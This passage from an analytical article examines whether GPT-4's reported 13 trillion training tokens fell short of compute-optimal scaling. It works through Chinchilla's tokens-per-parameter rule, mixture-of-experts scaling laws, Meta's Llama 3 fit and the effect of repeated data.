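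DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better on nearly every other test. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for matching training data to model size.

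OpenAI could have known about the rule before it started training GPT-4. DeepMind published the rule in March 2022, and Thompson puts the start of training in May.

### Was GPT-4 short by half?

In the copy of Peleg's thread that Thompson archived, Peleg writes that OpenAI needed "2x the tokens" to follow Chinchilla, and concludes that the company was struggling to find high-quality data. He doesn't show his calculation. At 20 tokens per parameter, there are at least three ways to do it:

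| Parameters counted | Parameters (billions) | Optimal tokens (trillions) | Multiple of 13 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's total parameters | 1,800 | 36 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4's active parameters | 280 | 5.6 | 0.43 |
| A dense model with GPT-4's compute | 423 | 8.5 | 0.65 |

The last row is for a hypothetical dense model trained with the same compute. With N parameters and 20N tokens, training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. Setting this equal to 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 423 billion parameters.

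None of these results is double the 13 trillion. A target of 26 trillion tokens would imply 1.3 trillion parameters, which matches neither count in the leak. GPT-4 falls short of the rule only if its total parameters are counted. By its active parameters, it saw 2.3 times as many tokens as the rule recommends. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections support this. For a dense model the size of Gopher, which has as many parameters as GPT-4 reportedly uses for each token, they give 5.9 trillion tokens in a table and 6.8 trillion in the text.

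Peleg's claim also leaves out the extra compute that more tokens would require. Training GPT-4 on 36 trillion tokens would have taken 2.8 times the compute, or nearly nine months on the reported chips instead of about three. If OpenAI had doubled the tokens to 26 trillion without using more compute, it would have had to halve the active parameters to about 140 billion.

### Why mixtures of experts need a different rule

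DeepMind's rule uses a single parameter count, but a mixture of experts has two, total and active. Extra experts let a model store more but add hardly any arithmetic per token, so neither count can simply replace the one in the rule.

Early research on these models couldn't supply a better ratio. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tried six model sizes, 2 to 512 experts and three ways of routing tokens. Adding experts lowered the loss, but less so in larger models. But they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, so their results can't show how many tokens are best. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that the fixed number might also have made the experts look less useful than they are.

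That warning seems to have been right. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied the number of tokens along with the size of the model and of its experts. They found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws for such models. Only two treat total parameters, active parameters and tokens as separate variables, and both suggest using more tokens per active parameter.

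In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) held compute fixed and varied the share of experts that stay idle for each token (14 out of 16 in GPT-4's reported design). As that share rises, the best model has more parameters in total but fewer active ones, so the same compute covers more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new training runs. But Abnar and colleagues also found that a model can have too many total parameters for its compute and end up undertrained. GPT-4's 1.8 trillion may have been too many, though the 20-token rule can't establish that.

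The other law gives actual ratios. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, ran over 280 experiments in which they varied the number of experts, the active parameters and the tokens. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, their formula gives these optima:

- dense model: 18.8 billion parameters and 88.6 billion tokens, or 4.7 tokens per parameter
- 16 experts: 13.2 billion active parameters and 126.5 billion tokens, or 9.6 tokens per active parameter

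So 16 experts double the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. If the same doubling applied to Chinchilla's ratio of 20, the optimal amount of data for GPT-4's active parameters would be about 11 trillion tokens, close to the 13 trillion OpenAI reportedly used.

This step is shaky, though. Ludziejewski and colleagues get about 5 tokens per parameter for dense models, a quarter of DeepMind's figure, so their setup must differ from DeepMind's in some important way. The effect of the experts also shrinks as compute grows: 16 experts multiply the ratio by 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, by 3.0 at 10²¹ and by 2.0 at 10²². *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), which reanalyses these results, also notes that the effect is weaker with more compute. GPT-4's compute was about 2,000 times the largest of these three amounts. If we extend the trend that far, a model with 16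 experts needs fewer tokens per active parameter than a dense model, which is the opposite of what the experiments found. So the formula isn't reliable at GPT-4's scale. The experiments make it likely that a mixture of experts needs more than 20 tokens per active parameter, but they don't show how many more.

### The optimum for dense models has moved too

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has survived one serious check. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate DeepMind's third method, the fitted formula. They recovered the data for 240 training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. DeepMind's version of the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted its other two methods and its own choice for Chinchilla. This happened because DeepMind had averaged the errors instead of adding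 them up, which made the fitting software stop too early.

The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter. For GPT-4's compute, it gives roughly 460 billion parameters and 7.8 trillion tokens, close to the simple rule's 8.5 trillion. At the faulty ratio of 70 tokens per parameter, even GPT-4's active parameters would have needed about 20 trillion tokens, so anyone who relied on that ratio in 2023 would have thought GPT-4 was trained on too little data.

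Meta later got a higher ratio from its own data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on its Llama 3 models, describes experiments with dense models at budgets of up to 10²² FLOP. Meta extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its budget for the largest model, and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. In Meta's fit, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power of 0.53. Scaling down to GPT-4's compute gives:

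16.55 trillion × (2.15 ÷ 3.8)^0.53 ≈ 12.2 trillion tokens

At six operations per parameter per token, this allows for about 290 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis reported 13 trillion tokens and 280 billion active parameters.

The match is close, but it may be chance. Meta's fit is for dense models, and OpenAI could not have known it in 2022. Meta's published formula, tokens = 0.29 × compute^0.53, also yields only 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not 16.55 trillion. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since the largest values that round to 0.29 and 0.53 still give just 14.3 trillion. At GPT-4's compute, the printed formula yields 7.7 trillion tokens, close to the corrected Chinchilla result. The 16.55 trillion figure is probably the better guide, since Meta used it to choose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model, but the discrepancy shows how sensitive such a long extrapolation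 is to small changes in the exponent.

The optimum could also be higher than 12 trillion. If Meta's ratio is right and using 16 experts doubles it, the best use of GPT-4's compute would have been to train about 210 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens. These calculations put the optimum between about 8 and 17 trillion tokens, with 13 trillion near the middle. Missing the optimum by a moderate amount would have raised the loss only slightly, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the loss varies less around the optimum as compute grows.

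All of these optima minimise the loss for a given training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule is optimal only in that sense. A company that sells access to a model also pays for every answer the model generates, and a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. Patel and Wong therefore think it makes sense to train any model for public use well past the Chinchilla ratio. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argues that developers moved in this direction in 2023, when demand for AI products turned out far higher than they had probably expected. With hindsight, OpenAI might have preferred to train a smaller model on more than 13 trillion tokens.

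### What the repeats cost

DeepMind trained its models without repeating data, so the Chinchilla rule assumes that every token is new. More than half of GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens were repeats.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested how much repeated data helps. It covered more than 400 dense models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs, or passes through the data. In one comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens. Up to about four epochs, repetition made no significant difference to scores on language tasks. After about 16 epochs, further repetition helped very little.

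They summarised the results in a formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as the repeated data:

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first reading. R\* is a constant that determines how quickly repeats lose their value, and the experiments put it at about 15.4. If 20% of the tokens GPT-4 saw were code, OpenAI repeated 5.2 trillion tokens of text once and 0.65 trillion tokens of code three times:

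- text: 5.2 + 5.2 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−1/15.4)) ≈ 10.2 trillion
- code: 0.65 + 0.65 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 2.4 trillion

Before rounding, these add up to 12.7 trillion, so the repeats had the same effect as training on about 3% less data. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that raises the loss by only about 0.02%.

This calculation applies the formula to a model far larger than those in the experiments. GPT-4 reportedly has 32 times as many active parameters as the largest of them and about 200 times as many in total, and a model that large might learn more from the first reading and less from the second. Muennighoff and colleagues also repeated every part of a dataset equally often. They cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse, although four readings of code is far less repetition.

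A less favourable constant doesn't change the result much. One alternative fit by Muennighoff and colleagues, which matched their data somewhat less well, has an R\* of only 2.9. With that value, GPT-4's data would be worth 11.5 trillion fresh tokens, a loss of 12%.

The formula is still in use, but how much a model gains from repeated data may depend on its type. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the formula to compare ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, with diffusion models. The diffusion models did better when data was scarce. A mixture of experts could likewise have its own constant in the formula, so the 3% is a rough estimate for GPT-4.

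### Was OpenAI short of good text?

Peleg inferred a data shortage from the supposed twofold shortfall, but that calculation was wrong, so it doesn't support his conclusion. The repeated data is better evidence of a shortage. A repeated token takes as much compute as a fresh one and is slightly less useful, so a developer with 13 trillion equally good fresh tokens would have had no reason to repeat any. Repetition was also unusual when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Muennighoff and colleagues note that most earlier large language models had been trained for a single epoch and that some researchers had advised against reusing data. Their own results, which were more reassuring about repetition, came out two months after GPT-4's release, though OpenAI may have run similar experiments privately.

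But OpenAI didn't have to be short of text to choose repetition. *Will we run out of data?* puts the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, but collecting, filtering or licensing more of it would have taken time and money, and some of it would have been worse than what OpenAI already had. According to the formula, a second reading of good text is 97% as useful as fresh text of the same quality. Repeating good text would therefore have been better than adding new text that was just 4% less useful, even if the new text was free.

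The same reasoning can explain why OpenAI would have repeated code more often than text. Good code was probably scarcer than good text, relative to how much of each OpenAI wanted, and even a fourth reading of code helps a model about 85% as much as new code would. If the leaked epoch counts are right, OpenAI had fewer than 13 trillion distinct tokens that it considered good enough to use. But repeating data so few times works almost as well as adding new data, so the shortage probably did GPT-4 little harm.
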